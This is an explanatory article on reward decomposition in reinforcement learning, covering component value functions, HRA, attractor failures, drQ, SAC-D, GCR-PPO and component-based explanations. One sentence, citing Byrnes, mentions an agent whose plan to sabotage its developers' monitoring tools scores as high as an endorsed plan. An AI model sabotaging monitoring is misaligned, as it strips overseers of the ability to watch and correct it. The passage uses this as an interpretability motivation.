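# Reward decomposition and whether reinforcement learning agents keep reward components separate internally

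## What would it mean for an agent to keep reward components separate?

Reinforcement learning trains software, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The reward often has several parts. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) lists those for Lunar Lander, a standard test problem in which the agent lands a simulated spacecraft. They include a bonus for landing, a penalty for crashing, penalties for firing the main and side engines, and terms for position, speed, tilt and leg contact. Developers of language and vision models also build rewards from several parts. For example, Visual-ARFT, a method for fine-tuning models that take in both images and text, adds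 a score for accuracy to a score for following the required format. *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in LVLM* (2026) analyses this design mathematically.

When a reward is the sum of several parts, each part is a reward component, and reward decomposition means tracking the components individually instead of only their sum. Some agents are designed to predict the future total of each component, but most predict only the future total of the sum. It is an open question whether the components stay distinguishable inside an agent that predicts only the sum, and the answer depends a good deal on what "separate" means.

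### The basic vocabulary

At each step, the agent is in a situation, called a state, and picks an action. It then receives a reward and enters a new state. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, usually a probability for each action in each state.

Some actions pay off only much later, so agents learn to predict more than the next reward. The quantity they predict is the return, the total of all future rewards, with distant ones counting for less:

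$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*), so the agent has a mild reason to reach rewards sooner. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward matters.

The environment and the policy usually both involve chance, so the same state can lead to different returns. The value function gives the expected, or average, return from a state if the agent follows a given policy from there on. The Q-function gives the expected return if the agent takes a particular action in that state and then follows the policy. Both depend on the policy, so a chess position that is worth a lot to a master may be worth little to a beginner.

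Many agents have an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates value in order to train the actor. When an action turns out better than the critic estimated, training makes that action more likely; the size of the difference is called the advantage. Actor and critic are typically neural networks, which pass the input through a series of hidden layers as a long list of numbers. Murphy says the two commonly share one network with two kinds of output, a single number for the value and a list of numbers for the policy. The shared hidden layers are called the trunk, and the final layer that turns their activity into a value estimate is the value head. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, presents the same layout as a shared trunk with separate actor and critic heads. Other agents use two networks with no layers in common.

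A single-head agent's critic has one output, the estimate for the whole reward, while a multi-head agent's critic has one output per reward component.

### From a sum of rewards to a sum of values

Write the composite reward as a weighted sum of components, where the weight $w_c$ fixes how much component $c$ counts:

$$R(s,a) = \sum_c w_c R_c(s,a)$$

Now take a single run of the agent. The composite return on that run is the weighted sum of the component returns, because both add up the same discounted numbers in a different order. Averaging over many runs preserves the relation, since the average of a sum always equals the sum of the averages, even when the components rise and fall together. Mathematicians call this the linearity of expectation. It follows that, for a fixed policy π,

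$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_c w_c Q_c^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Here $Q_c^{\pi}$ is the component value, the expected return counting only component $c$. MacGlashan and colleagues prove the identity in a few lines. They also point out that it is less restrictive than it looks, because although the components have to combine linearly, each can be as complicated a function of the state as the designer likes.

For example, suppose a delivery robot receives a reward for parcels and a penalty for damage, both with weight 1. In state A, it is at the entrance to a crowded loading bay, with many parcels in reach and many things to bump into. In state B, it is in a quiet corridor.

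| State | Parcel value | Damage value | Composite value | Composite value if damage counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (loading bay) | +8 | −3 | 5 | 2 |
| B (corridor) | +5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

A single-head critic outputs 5 for both states. If the robot's owner then decides that damage should count double, anyone who has the component values can redo the sum and get 2 for A and 5 for B. The totals alone are not enough, because 5 could also be the sum of +20 and −15. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) make this complaint about ordinary Q-values in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*: a person can see how much the agent prefers one action to another, but not the advantages and drawbacks behind the preference. Byrnes (2021) raises the same problem for safety in *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability*. A plan to sabotage the developers' monitoring tools and a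 plan they would endorse can both have a high value, and a person cannot tell them apart from the value alone.

The identity holds for only one policy at a time. The new totals of 2 and 5 apply to the robot's current policy, and MacGlashan and colleagues warn that changing the weights does not show what to expect after the agent retrains with them. The identity also fails if each component's value is computed under its own best policy. A robot trained only on the parcel reward would go to A and expect 8, and one trained only on the damage reward would go to B and expect 0. These add up to 8, which is more than the robot can expect from either state.

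Linearity can also fail when the advantage is calculated. Some methods for fine-tuning language models sample a group of answers to one question and divide each answer's advantage by the spread of scores in the group. *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in LVLM* notes that the spread of a summed reward does not equal the sum of its components' spreads. The components' normalised advantages therefore do not add up exactly to the composite reward's normalised advantage.

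*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) splits value by time step, which shows when the agent expects reward. This method can be combined with a split by component. In research on teams of agents, "value decomposition" instead means dividing a team's value among its members.

### Outputs, readable components and changeable components

People who ask whether an agent keeps its components separate may have any of three properties in mind.

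The designer decides whether an agent has separate outputs, and anyone can check by reading the code. A multi-head critic for the robot, for example, has one head for parcels and one for damage. Anderson and colleagues separated the components further in a small strategy game they made. They gave each of six reward types its own network, and the agent chose actions based on the sum of the six outputs.

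Whether components are readable depends on what the hidden layers contain. A researcher can record the trunk's activity in many states, measure the component values by letting the agent continue from those states, and then fit a linear probe, a weighted sum of the recorded numbers that predicts, say, the damage value. If the probe also works in states not used for fitting, the hidden activity carries the damage value in a simple form. A single-head agent might pass or fail this test. For example, one trunk's last layer might hold two numbers, 8 and −3 in state A and 5 and 0 in state B, which the value head adds. Another's might hold only the total, 5 in both states. The two critics give identical outputs and therefore have identical training errors, but a probe on the last layer can recover the damage value only from the first trunk.

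Whether components are changeable is a causal question, so researchers test it with an intervention, a deliberate change to the network's input, activity or weights. In the two-number trunk, a researcher could overwrite the −3 with −6. The critic's total for A should then fall from 5 to 2 while the parcel number stays at 8. If the actor relies on the same activity, the robot should also begin to favour the corridor.

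None of these properties guarantees the next. Separate outputs come closest, because when linear heads sit on a shared trunk, the trunk's last layer must encode whatever the heads output. But those outputs are estimates and can be wrong. In Lunar Lander, MacGlashan and colleagues saw predictions for the crash component oscillate around zero, sometimes becoming positive, although crashing can only reduce reward. The guarantee also covers only the critic. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin and McInroe (2025) found that when actor and critic have separate representations, the critic's specialises in value and in how the environment changes, while the actor's tends towards information relevant to choosing actions. They did not study reward components, but their result suggests that a critic could well hold a clear damage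 estimate that is absent from the network controlling the robot.

Being able to read a component from the network is even weaker evidence that the component can be changed separately, because a probe needs only something that reliably correlates with it. Suppose the trunk encodes how many obstacles are in view. That count predicts damage well, so a probe for damage will pick it up. Changing the count might do nothing, if the value head gives it almost no weight, or it might make the robot swerve around objects that are not there. In either case, the researcher has not changed only how much damage matters to the robot.

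### Choosing still takes a comparison

Even an agent with all three properties has to pick one action, so it must somehow weigh parcels against damage. Byrnes says that comparing options takes a single number, which the agent can get by adding up the components. A commenter objected that an ordering of the options would be enough. Byrnes accepted the correction but could think of no practical scheme that differed fundamentally from single numbers. MacGlashan and colleagues' agent likewise predicts a value for each component but uses the composite value whenever it updates its policy.

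Adding the components is the usual rule, but there are others. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) considers several ways of ranking policies that collect more than one kind of reward, and the robot's two states can stand in for the policies. A lexicographic rule that compares damage first, and parcels only to break ties, ranks B higher. So does a rule that compares the worst components, since 0 beats −3. A lexicographic rule that compares parcels first ranks A higher. The paper proves that a single-number reward that depends only on the current step can reproduce a rule's ranking if and only if the rule is a weighted sum. Training on a composite reward therefore commits the designer to a fixed exchange rate between parcels and damage.

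### One scale or several

Whether an agent keeps reward components separate is related to whether trained agents rank all outcomes on one scale. The relevant assumption in decision theory is completeness, which means that for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. The essay *There are no coherence theorems* explains why this is a substantive assumption. An agent may instead have a preferential gap, where it neither prefers one option nor is indifferent between them. Slightly improving one option can distinguish a gap from indifference, because an indifferent agent will then prefer the improved option, while an agent with a gap may still have no preference.

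The robot can be either kind of agent with the same component values. If it adds them up, A and B tie at 5, and raising A's parcel value to 8.1 breaks the tie. If it prefers an option only when that option is at least as good on every component and better on one, then A and B are incomparable, and they stay incomparable when A's parcel value rises to 8.1. The robot will still go somewhere, but as the essay argues, having to choose does not show that an agent has a complete ranking, because it may be choosing arbitrarily.

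Researchers disagree about whether a capable agent could have such gaps in its preferences without losing out. The argument against them is that the robot could swap A for B, which it does not consider worse, then swap B for a slightly worse version of A, and end up with less than it started with. *There are no coherence theorems* answers that the robot can avoid this by never accepting an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), many decision theorists do not think rationality requires complete preferences. *Why Not Subagents?* describes an argument that a system with incomplete preferences that cannot be exploited in this way amounts to a committee whose members each maximise their own utility. On that view, separate reward components could be the members, and the rule for combining them would determine whether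 the committee has a single ranking.

Some evidence suggests that real systems lean towards one scale. *Utility Engineering* (2025) examined language models' preferences over 500 written outcomes and found that a single utility function, which assigns one number to each outcome, fit those preferences more accurately as the models grew larger. Training may contribute to this. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that people who supply preference data for alignment generally have to pick one of two options and cannot call them incomparable, so the data contain no examples of options marked as incomparable.

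A utility function that fits a system's choices also doesn't show how the system works internally. The two-number robot and the one-number robot make the same choices, and one utility function describes both perfectly. The two-number robot puts its numbers on a common scale only at the last step, where the head adds them, and someone could in principle replace that addition with different weights or a different rule. The one-number robot's last layer contains only values already on the common scale. To find out which robot a trained agent resembles, researchers have to look at its hidden activity and intervene on it.

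## How do agents learn a separate value for each component?

An agent that predicts each reward component separately learns in nearly the same way as one that predicts only the sum. In the ordinary case, when action a in state s brings reward r and leads to state s′, the agent moves its old estimate part of the way towards a better-informed one:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma\,Q(s',a')\,\big]$$

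The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves toward the target, which is the quantity in brackets. The target is the reward the agent has just received plus its existing estimate of future reward, so a distant reward affects earlier estimates one step back at a time.

To learn component values, a designer keeps one estimate per component and replaces r with that component's reward, r_c. The designer must also choose a′, the next action that the target assumes. Sarsa, a standard learning rule, uses the action the agent actually takes next, even if it was chosen at random to explore. Q-learning, another standard rule, uses the action with the highest estimated value, even if the agent takes a different one. Both rules work well with a single estimate, but the choice matters much more with several, because component values add up to the composite value only if they all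 assume the same policy.

### Subagents and an arbitrator

Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built a complex agent out of simpler subagents, each with its own reward function and learning process. Each subagent sends a Q-value for every available action to a central arbitrator, which adds up the values for each action and picks the action with the highest total.

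Sending values to the arbitrator works better than sending recommendations. Suppose the delivery robot can go left, straight on or right. The parcel subagent values these actions at 10, 9 and 0, and the damage subagent values them at −10, −1 and 0. The parcel subagent would recommend left and the damage subagent would recommend right. Each of those actions has a total value of 0, while going straight on has a total value of 8. An arbitrator that received only the two recommendations would miss the best action.

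In Q-decomposition, each subagent learns by Sarsa:

$$Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_c(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r_c + \gamma\,Q_c(s',a_{\text{next}})\,\big]$$

Here $a_{\text{next}}$ is the action the whole agent takes next, so it is the same for every subagent. Each subagent therefore estimates its component's value under the agent's actual behaviour during training. Russell and Zimdars found that this leads to a globally optimal policy, whereas having each subagent run Q-learning on its own reward leads to a suboptimal one.

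Agents also explore during training, however, often by taking a random action with some small probability ε and the best-looking action otherwise. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019) point out in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* that developers usually switch exploration off after training, but the Sarsa estimates still include it. An agent that walks safely along a cliff edge may therefore have a clearly negative cliff value, because random steps sometimes took it over the edge in training. Lowering ε does not solve this, because comparing the chosen action with the alternatives requires accurate values for the alternatives too, and the agent learns those only by trying them.

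### One head per reward

Van Seijen and his co-authors at Microsoft split the reward to make learning faster. Their paper, *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), starts from the observation that the value function of a complicated game can depend on everything on the screen at once, while the value of a single fruit depends on little more than where the agent and that fruit are. The architecture, HRA for short, is a multi-head network, usually with a shared trunk. Each head learns by Q-learning on its own reward:

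$$Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_c(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r_c + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_c(s',a')\,\big]$$

The agent then picks the action with the highest sum across heads. Each head estimates value as if, from the next step on, the agent will do whatever is best for that component alone. Van Seijen and colleagues knew that the resulting sum is generally not the true optimal value. They accepted a good but suboptimal policy in exchange for values that were easier to learn.

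One experiment compared HRA with a deep Q-network (DQN), the standard neural-network version of Q-learning. The agent had to collect five fruits placed among ten possible locations in a grid. Both methods used the same network, which had ten heads and a fixed final layer that added their outputs. DQN trained the network on the error in the sum, while HRA trained it on the error in each head. HRA learned clearly better. Having ten heads does not by itself give a network ten component values, because DQN's training only required the total to be correct and did not require any head to match its fruit.

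### The agent that never leaves

Adding up the values from different heads can lead to very bad decisions if each value is based on a different future. Suppose an agent stands one step from two exits. Each exit ends the episode and gives a reward of 1, the left exit on one component and the right exit on the other. The agent can also wait, which gives no reward and leaves it where it is. The discount factor is 0.9.

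Leaving by the left exit has a value of 1 for the left head and 0 for the right head, a total of 1. Leaving by the right exit also totals 1. Each head calculates the value of waiting from its own best next action, which is the left exit for the left head and the right exit for the right head, so both values are 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The total for waiting is 1.8, so the agent waits. The values are the same at the next step, so it waits again. It never collects a reward, although its heads keep predicting a total of 1.8.

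The sum is wrong because it counts the payoff from both exits when the agent can use only one. More training would not help, since each head has correctly learned what an agent pursuing only its component could get.

Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, analysed this example for any two payoffs, r₁ and r₂. Waiting scores γ(r₁ + r₂), so it beats leaving whenever γ is greater than the larger payoff divided by the sum of the two. With equal payoffs, any discount factor above 0.5 traps the agent. The trouble comes from a general inequality, which holds for any positive weights:

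$$\sum_c w_c \max_{a} Q_c(s,a) \;\ge\; \max_{a} \sum_c w_c\, Q_c(s,a)$$

The left side uses the best action for each component separately, while the right side uses one action for all of them. The two sides are equal if some action is best for every component, and otherwise the left side is larger. HRA's values are therefore most inflated where the components conflict, which is also where a designer most needs them to be accurate.

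Laroche and colleagues call a state an attractor if an agent with such heads would choose to stay there whenever it could. They compare the situation to Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves because it cannot choose between food and water. The comparison is superficial because the donkey's options are equally good and a coin toss would save it, whereas the agent at the exits clearly prefers to wait, and adding randomness to its choices does not remove the error. An agent can also be trapped while moving, if it wanders around a set of attractors indefinitely without completing any goal.

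Attractors arise easily in navigation. In one of the paper's examples, the agent stands against a wall with three fruits around it, and moving towards any one of them takes it further from the other two. With discount factor γ, each such move scores γ + 2γ³, while walking into the wall scores 3γ², which is higher whenever γ is between 0.5 and 1.

A low enough discount factor prevents this. Laroche and colleagues prove that a state cannot be an attractor if every move can be undone, no reward is negative, and γ is at most 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of actions. With four directions of movement, the limit is 1/3. A reward of 1 that is ten steps away is then worth about 0.00002, so the agent nearly ignores distant rewards.

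The experimenters tested the theory in Pac-Boy, a simplified version of Ms. Pac-Man with up to 75 fruits and two ghosts that move at random. Each possible fruit location had its own learner. With γ at 0.9 and each learner assuming the agent would take the actions best for that learner, the agent went straight to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. With γ at 0.4, the agent played almost optimally, since heading for the nearest fruit is a good strategy in this game. But when the experimenters added random noise to the rewards, the agent with the lower γ could no longer detect distant fruit reliably and scored lower.

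Juozapaitis and colleagues saw the same failure in Cliffworld, a small grid containing cliffs, gold, a monster and treasure. Their HRA agent reached the cell directly below a treasure chest, then pushed against the wall beside it until time ran out. Taking the treasure would have ended the episode, so the gold head gave a higher value to any action that kept the episode going. It calculated values as if the agent would go back for gold, while the treasure head calculated them as if the agent would take the treasure later.

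### What the Ms. Pac-Man record rested on

In 2017, HRA was best known for playing the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man to 999,990 points, the highest score the game can display before the counter rolls over to zero. The best human score van Seijen and colleagues knew of was 266,330.

The system that did this was very different from a network with a few heads that learns from pixels. The team first extracted the positions of the game's objects from the screen and fed them in as 11 separate maps: one for Ms. Pac-Man, one for each of the four ghosts, one for each ghost in its edible blue state, one for the bonus fruit, and one for all the pellets. They also added a penalty of 1,000 for touching a ghost, which the game's score does not include.

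The system then learned close to 1,800 small value functions, each estimating how readily Ms. Pac-Man could reach one location on one of the game's four mazes. These were simple enough to store as tables, without a neural network. According to Microsoft's *Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA) Achieving super-human performance on Ms. Pac-Man*, each maze had about 160 heads, one for every pellet, ghost, blue ghost and fruit. A pellet's head multiplied the value function for the pellet's location by the points the pellet was worth. A ghost's head switched from one location's value function to another as the ghost moved.

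This still fell short of the record, so the team added a component that stored every sequence of actions that had taken Ms. Pac-Man through a level alive. When the same level came up again, this component gave the stored actions such a high value that the agent repeated them. Replaying worked because the game always began the same way and its apparent randomness was predictable. *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* openly describes the experiment as exploiting a weakness in the evaluation.

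Without stored sequences, HRA scored 25,304 from the fixed start and 23,770 from random starting points. Human players averaged a little over 15,000 on both tests, and the best earlier learning systems had scored 6,673 and 2,251. The hand-built object maps do not explain the gap by themselves, because A3C, a standard single-value method, scored 2,423 with object positions and 2,168 with pixels. But A3C lacked the location-by-location value functions and the other game knowledge built into HRA's heads, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of splitting the reward.

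The record-setting system also avoided the rule that traps the agent at the two exits. Its value functions estimated the return if Ms. Pac-Man moved at random from the next step on. Because all the heads use this same policy, their values add up correctly to the composite value of moving at random. At the two exits, each head's value for waiting would be about 0.43. The total of 0.86 is less than the value of 1 for leaving, so the agent would leave.

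Value estimates that assume random moves are too pessimistic near danger for an agent that chooses its moves. When few pellets remained, the ghost heads outweighed the pellet heads and Ms. Pac-Man had trouble finishing levels, so the team had to rescale the heads. Laroche and colleagues saw the same problem in Pac-Boy, where an agent with random-policy learners rarely ate all the fruit.

### Estimating what the agent will really do

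Decomposed Q-learning, or drQ, removes the error with a small change. Juozapaitis and colleagues adapted it from an earlier algorithm for teams of agents. Before updating any component, the agent finds the action that is best for the sum:

$$a^{+} = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_c Q_c(s',a')$$

It then uses that action in every component's target:

$$Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_c(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r_c + \gamma\,Q_c(s',a^{+})\,\big]$$

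The rule now estimates each component's value under the policy that the agent will follow once it stops exploring. Unlike Sarsa, it can do this while the agent is still exploring.

Suppose the agent at the two exits starts with the faulty estimates, so each head's value for waiting is 0.9, and α is 1. As long as waiting has the highest total, each update multiplies both heads' values for waiting by 0.9. The total falls from 1.8 to 1.62, then to 1.46, and after six updates to 0.96. Leaving is now better, because either exit has a total value of 1. Suppose the agent breaks the tie between the exits by going left. From then on, the left head's value for waiting is 0.9, the right head's is 0, and the total stays at 0.9.

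| What each head assumes about later actions | Waiting, left head | Waiting, right head | Waiting, total | Leaving, total | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own best action (HRA) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1 | Waits forever |
| Random actions | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 1 | Leaves |
| The agent's actual choice (drQ) | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | Leaves |

The right head's component value of 0 is correct because the agent is not going to use the right exit, even though that exit is only one step away.

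Laroche and colleagues arrived at the same rule in 2017 and called it empathic planning, because each learner takes into account what the whole agent is about to do. The first version of their paper shows that if every learner sees the full state, the component updates add up to exactly the ordinary Q-learning update for the composite reward. The totals therefore develop as they would in an agent that had never split its reward, and since the agent acts on the totals, it also behaves the same way. The only drawback of keeping the components separate in this setting is the extra memory it requires.

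Standard results on Q-learning imply that the totals converge to the right values. Convergence is harder to prove for each component, because the usual proof relies on every update shrinking the largest remaining error, and drQ's component updates do not appear to do this early in learning. Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that they start to do so after a finite number of updates, so the components also converge to their correct values under the optimal policy. The proof applies to agents that store a separate number for every state and action and keep trying every action in every state.

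The guarantee no longer holds if each learner sees only part of the state, as in Pac-Boy, where a fruit's learner received only the agent's position and whether that fruit was still there. Such a learner cannot determine which action maximizes the sum and has to guess. Laroche and colleagues say their version still converged in every experiment. In Pac-Boy it played almost optimally at γ = 0.9, where the self-interested learners got stuck, and it performed much better with noisy rewards.

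Cliffworld is small enough to calculate the correct component values exactly. Juozapaitis and colleagues compared these values with the estimates of three agents, which used neural versions of drQ, Sarsa and HRA. The drQ and Sarsa agents found the best route, and their component estimates ended up almost exactly right. The HRA agent's estimates remained far from the values of the policy it was following.

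Researchers kept using HRA's rule even to explain agents to people, where this discrepancy matters most. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) trained agents to drive on a simulated highway and to play Ms. Pac-Man, and showed people each head's values as bars. They followed HRA in updating each head towards its own target. The bar for changing lanes therefore showed the lane-changing reward the agent could expect if it acted only to maximize that reward from then on, which may differ from what it would receive.

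### Separate values for continuous control

All these methods find the best action by comparing every option, which works for four directions of movement but not for a robot that can apply any amount of torque to each joint. For such tasks, developers usually train an actor as well as a critic. MacGlashan and colleagues describe how to split the critic. The designer gives it a head for each component, trains each head with the original algorithm's update but with that component's reward, and trains the actor on the sum as before.

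They applied the recipe to soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm, and called the result SAC-D. SAC rewards the actor for keeping its choices somewhat random, which helps it explore, and SAC-D treats this bonus as one more component. Each target uses a next action sampled from the current actor, so every component's estimate assumes the agent's current policy, including its randomness. In principle, this avoids the problem with the two exits.

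The straightforward version of SAC-D still performed significantly worse than SAC, partly because of how it handled overestimation. Any critic makes errors, and an actor trained to seek high values tends to find actions whose values the critic overestimates. SAC therefore trains two critics and uses the lower of their two estimates as the target. The straightforward version took the lower estimate for each component separately.

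Suppose one critic predicts +8 for parcels and −3 for damage, a total of 5, while the other predicts +6 and −2, a total of 4. SAC would use the lower total, 4. Taking the minimum for each component instead gives +6 and −3, a total of 3, which is lower than either critic's estimate. The sum is too low whenever the lowest estimates for different components come from different critics, just as HRA's sum of separate maximums is too high when its heads disagree about the best action.

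The repair was to choose between whole critics. SAC-D finds the critic with the lower composite value and takes all the component targets from it:

$$y_c = r_c + \gamma\,Q_c(s',a';\bar\theta_j), \qquad j = \arg\min_{k \in \{1,2\}} \sum_c w_c\,Q_c(s',a';\bar\theta_k)$$

Here $\bar\theta_1$ and $\bar\theta_2$ are the weights of slowly updated copies of the two critics. In the example, the second critic would provide the targets, +6 and −2.

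MacGlashan and colleagues' other repair reduces interference between heads during learning. Each head's error produces a gradient, the direction in which to change the network's weights to reduce that error. When heads share layers, a change that helps one can harm another, and a head with very large errors can dominate the rest. The team used an existing method, conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad). At each step, it looks for a change close to the average gradient that helps the least-improved head as much as possible. In practice, it gave less weight to heads with larger errors.

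They compared the variants with SAC in eight simulated environments: Lunar Lander, two versions of a two-legged walker, and five tasks in which a body has to move forward. Each reward was already a sum, so the team only had to expose its terms, which ranged from two in one task to nine in Lunar Lander. They kept SAC's published settings and trained each method ten times per environment.

With both repairs, SAC-D scored slightly higher than SAC overall, although its results varied more. The two scored about the same in most environments. The main gain was in the harder walking task, which has obstacles, and it persisted when the team repeated the comparison with a different training set-up. MacGlashan and colleagues, who had set out only to match SAC, cautiously suggest that predicting several quantities may sometimes help a network learn useful features.

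The gradient repair was needed for Ant, a task with a four-legged body, where SAC-D with only the critic repair did much worse than SAC. Even an untrained ant rarely falls in a way that ends the episode, so the critic saw few endings. Each one produced a very large error because it cut off all future rewards and penalties. MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that SAC suffered less because positive and negative components partly cancel in a sum. If forward progress contributes +50 and motor penalties contribute −40, a sudden ending changes the composite value by only 10, but a critic with separate heads has errors of 50 and 40. When the researchers removed endings from the task, the gap between SAC and SAC-D shrank considerably.

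The result in Ant also shows that split and unsplit learning are no longer exactly equivalent in a neural network. The heads have to share weights, and errors that would cancel in a single estimate each affect those weights separately. The repairs also slow training. On the harder walking task, SAC ran at 174 training steps per second and SAC-D with only the critic repair ran at 142. SAC-D with both repairs ran at 26, because CAGrad solves a small optimisation problem at every step.

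### Multi-head PPO for robots

Summing the reward components first is still the usual practice. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2025) notes that most robot controllers trained by reinforcement learning combine many objectives into one number. The 2026 analysis of fine-tuning for vision-language models discussed earlier also starts from a summed score. But splitting the critic has become practical for large robot simulations, and Munn and colleagues' method, GCR-PPO, is one example.

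It builds on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm for training robots in simulation. PPO runs the current policy for a while, calculates an advantage for each action taken, and adjusts the actor by a limited amount before collecting new data. Its critic estimates the value of states, without a separate estimate for each action. GCR-PPO gives this critic K heads, one per reward component, and first calculates how far each head's prediction was off at each step:

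$$\delta_t^{(k)} = r_t^{(k)} + \gamma\,V^{(k)}(s_{t+1}) - V^{(k)}(s_t)$$

If the episode ends at that step, the middle term drops out. The component's advantage adds up these surprises over the following steps, with later ones counting for less:

$$A_t^{(k)} = \delta_t^{(k)} + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}^{(k)} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2}^{(k)} + \dots$$

The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the calculation relies on rewards the robot received versus the critic's predictions. All K heads learn from the same runs of the same policy, so each head estimates its component's future reward under the robot's current behaviour, rather than under behaviour that would suit that component alone. The component advantages add up to the advantage that a single-head critic would produce if its estimates equalled the sum of the heads' estimates.

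PPO implementations usually rescale advantages so that their spread in each batch is 1. Rescaling each component separately would change the task. If the advantages for forward progress have a spread of 10 and those for energy use a spread of 0.1, it would make energy a hundred times more important relative to progress than the designer intended. GCR-PPO instead divides every component by the spread of their sum, which preserves their proportions.

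GCR-PPO then computes the actor's update separately for each component. PPO limits each update by clipping. Once an action with a positive advantage has become sufficiently more likely, usually by 20%, it stops contributing to the update. GCR-PPO applies this rule to each component's advantage instead of the total. Suppose an action has an advantage of +10 on progress and −9 on energy, and has already become 50% more likely. In ordinary PPO, the total advantage is +1, so the action no longer contributes. With separate clipping, the progress term drops out, but the energy term remains and makes the action less likely. So even without further changes, a PPO agent with component-wise updates doesn't learn in quite the same way as one trained on the sum. Munn and colleagues report that clipping each component at the usual threshold works well in practice.

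GCR-PPO also divides the components into task terms, such as running at the right speed, and regularisers, such as penalties for high torque. If a regulariser's update would partly undo a task term's update, GCR-PPO removes the conflicting part of the regulariser's update and leaves the task term's update unchanged. When two task terms conflict, or two regularisers do, it treats both equally. The heads still estimate component values correctly under the resulting policy, but the actor no longer simply follows the composite reward.

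On 13 standard robot tasks, GCR-PPO achieved a higher average reward than PPO in 10, with a mean improvement of 4.6%. Munn and colleagues also made harder versions of a running task and a throwing task by adding objectives such as stride length and hip height. The mean improvement on those two was 41.2%, with most of it from the running task. Each training iteration took up to 54% longer, almost entirely because of the step that resolves conflicts.

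They also tested the multi-head critic with component-wise advantages and clipping but without conflict resolution. It beat PPO on only 7 of the 13 standard tasks, averaging 2.1% better across all 13, and did 12% worse on the two harder ones. Over all 15 tasks it averaged 0.2% better than PPO, compared with 9.5% for the full method. Having separate estimates therefore made little difference on its own, and most of the gain came from how the actor's update used them.

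## What do component values reveal about a decision?

With a separate value for each reward component, a person can see what an agent expects to gain and lose by taking one action instead of another. The simplest method is subtraction. If the agent prefers action a to action b in state s, the reward difference explanation (RDX) gives one number for each component c:

$$\Delta_c(s,a,b) = Q_c(s,a) - Q_c(s,b)$$

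A positive difference is a reason to choose a, and a negative difference is a reason to choose b. When all the weights are 1, the differences add up to the gap between the two composite values, so they account for the whole preference.

Suppose a lander is hovering beside its landing pad. It can fire a side engine to move towards the pad, or it can do nothing.

| Component | Fire the engine | Do nothing | Difference |
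|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | 40 | 34 | +6 |
| Angle | −2 | −5 | +3 |
| Fuel | −7 | −5 | −2 |
| Crash | −9 | −6 | −3 |
| Total | 22 | 18 | +4 |

The differences show that the agent accepts higher fuel use and a greater risk of crashing in return for a better chance of landing and a steadier angle.

### The shortest sufficient list of reasons

The real Lunar Lander task has eight or nine components, depending on how researchers divide its reward, and a chart with a bar for each can be hard to take in. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define the minimal sufficient explanation (MSX), which keeps only the reasons that settle the comparison. The first step is to add up the disadvantages of the preferred action:

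$$d = \sum_{c:\,\Delta_c<0} |\Delta_c|$$

The positive part of the MSX is the smallest set of advantages that add up to more than d. A program can find it by adding advantages, starting with the largest, until the total exceeds d. In the lander example, d is 2 + 3 = 5. The advantage for landing is 6, so it makes up the whole positive part. The better angle also favours firing the engine, but the agent would make the same choice without it.

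The negative part shows why every reason in the positive part is necessary. It is the smallest set of disadvantages that adds up to more than the positive part does without its smallest reason. Here, landing is the only reason in the positive part, so removing it leaves 0 and a single disadvantage is enough. The rule selects the largest, which is crash. The explanation is that the agent fires the engine to land, despite the risk of crashing.

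If landing were worth only +4, the positive part would need both landing and angle, which total 7. Removing angle would leave 4, and the negative part would need both fuel and crash to exceed that. The MSX would then contain all four components and be no shorter than the RDX. If an action is better on every component, it has no disadvantages to outweigh, and Juozapaitis and colleagues treat both parts as empty.

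The MSX also depends on how the designer divides the reward. Suppose the designer split the landing component into two, one per leg, each with a difference of +3. Along with angle, there would be three advantages of +3, and any two would outweigh the disadvantages. Whether angle appeared in the explanation would then depend on an arbitrary rule for breaking ties, although the agent would behave as before.

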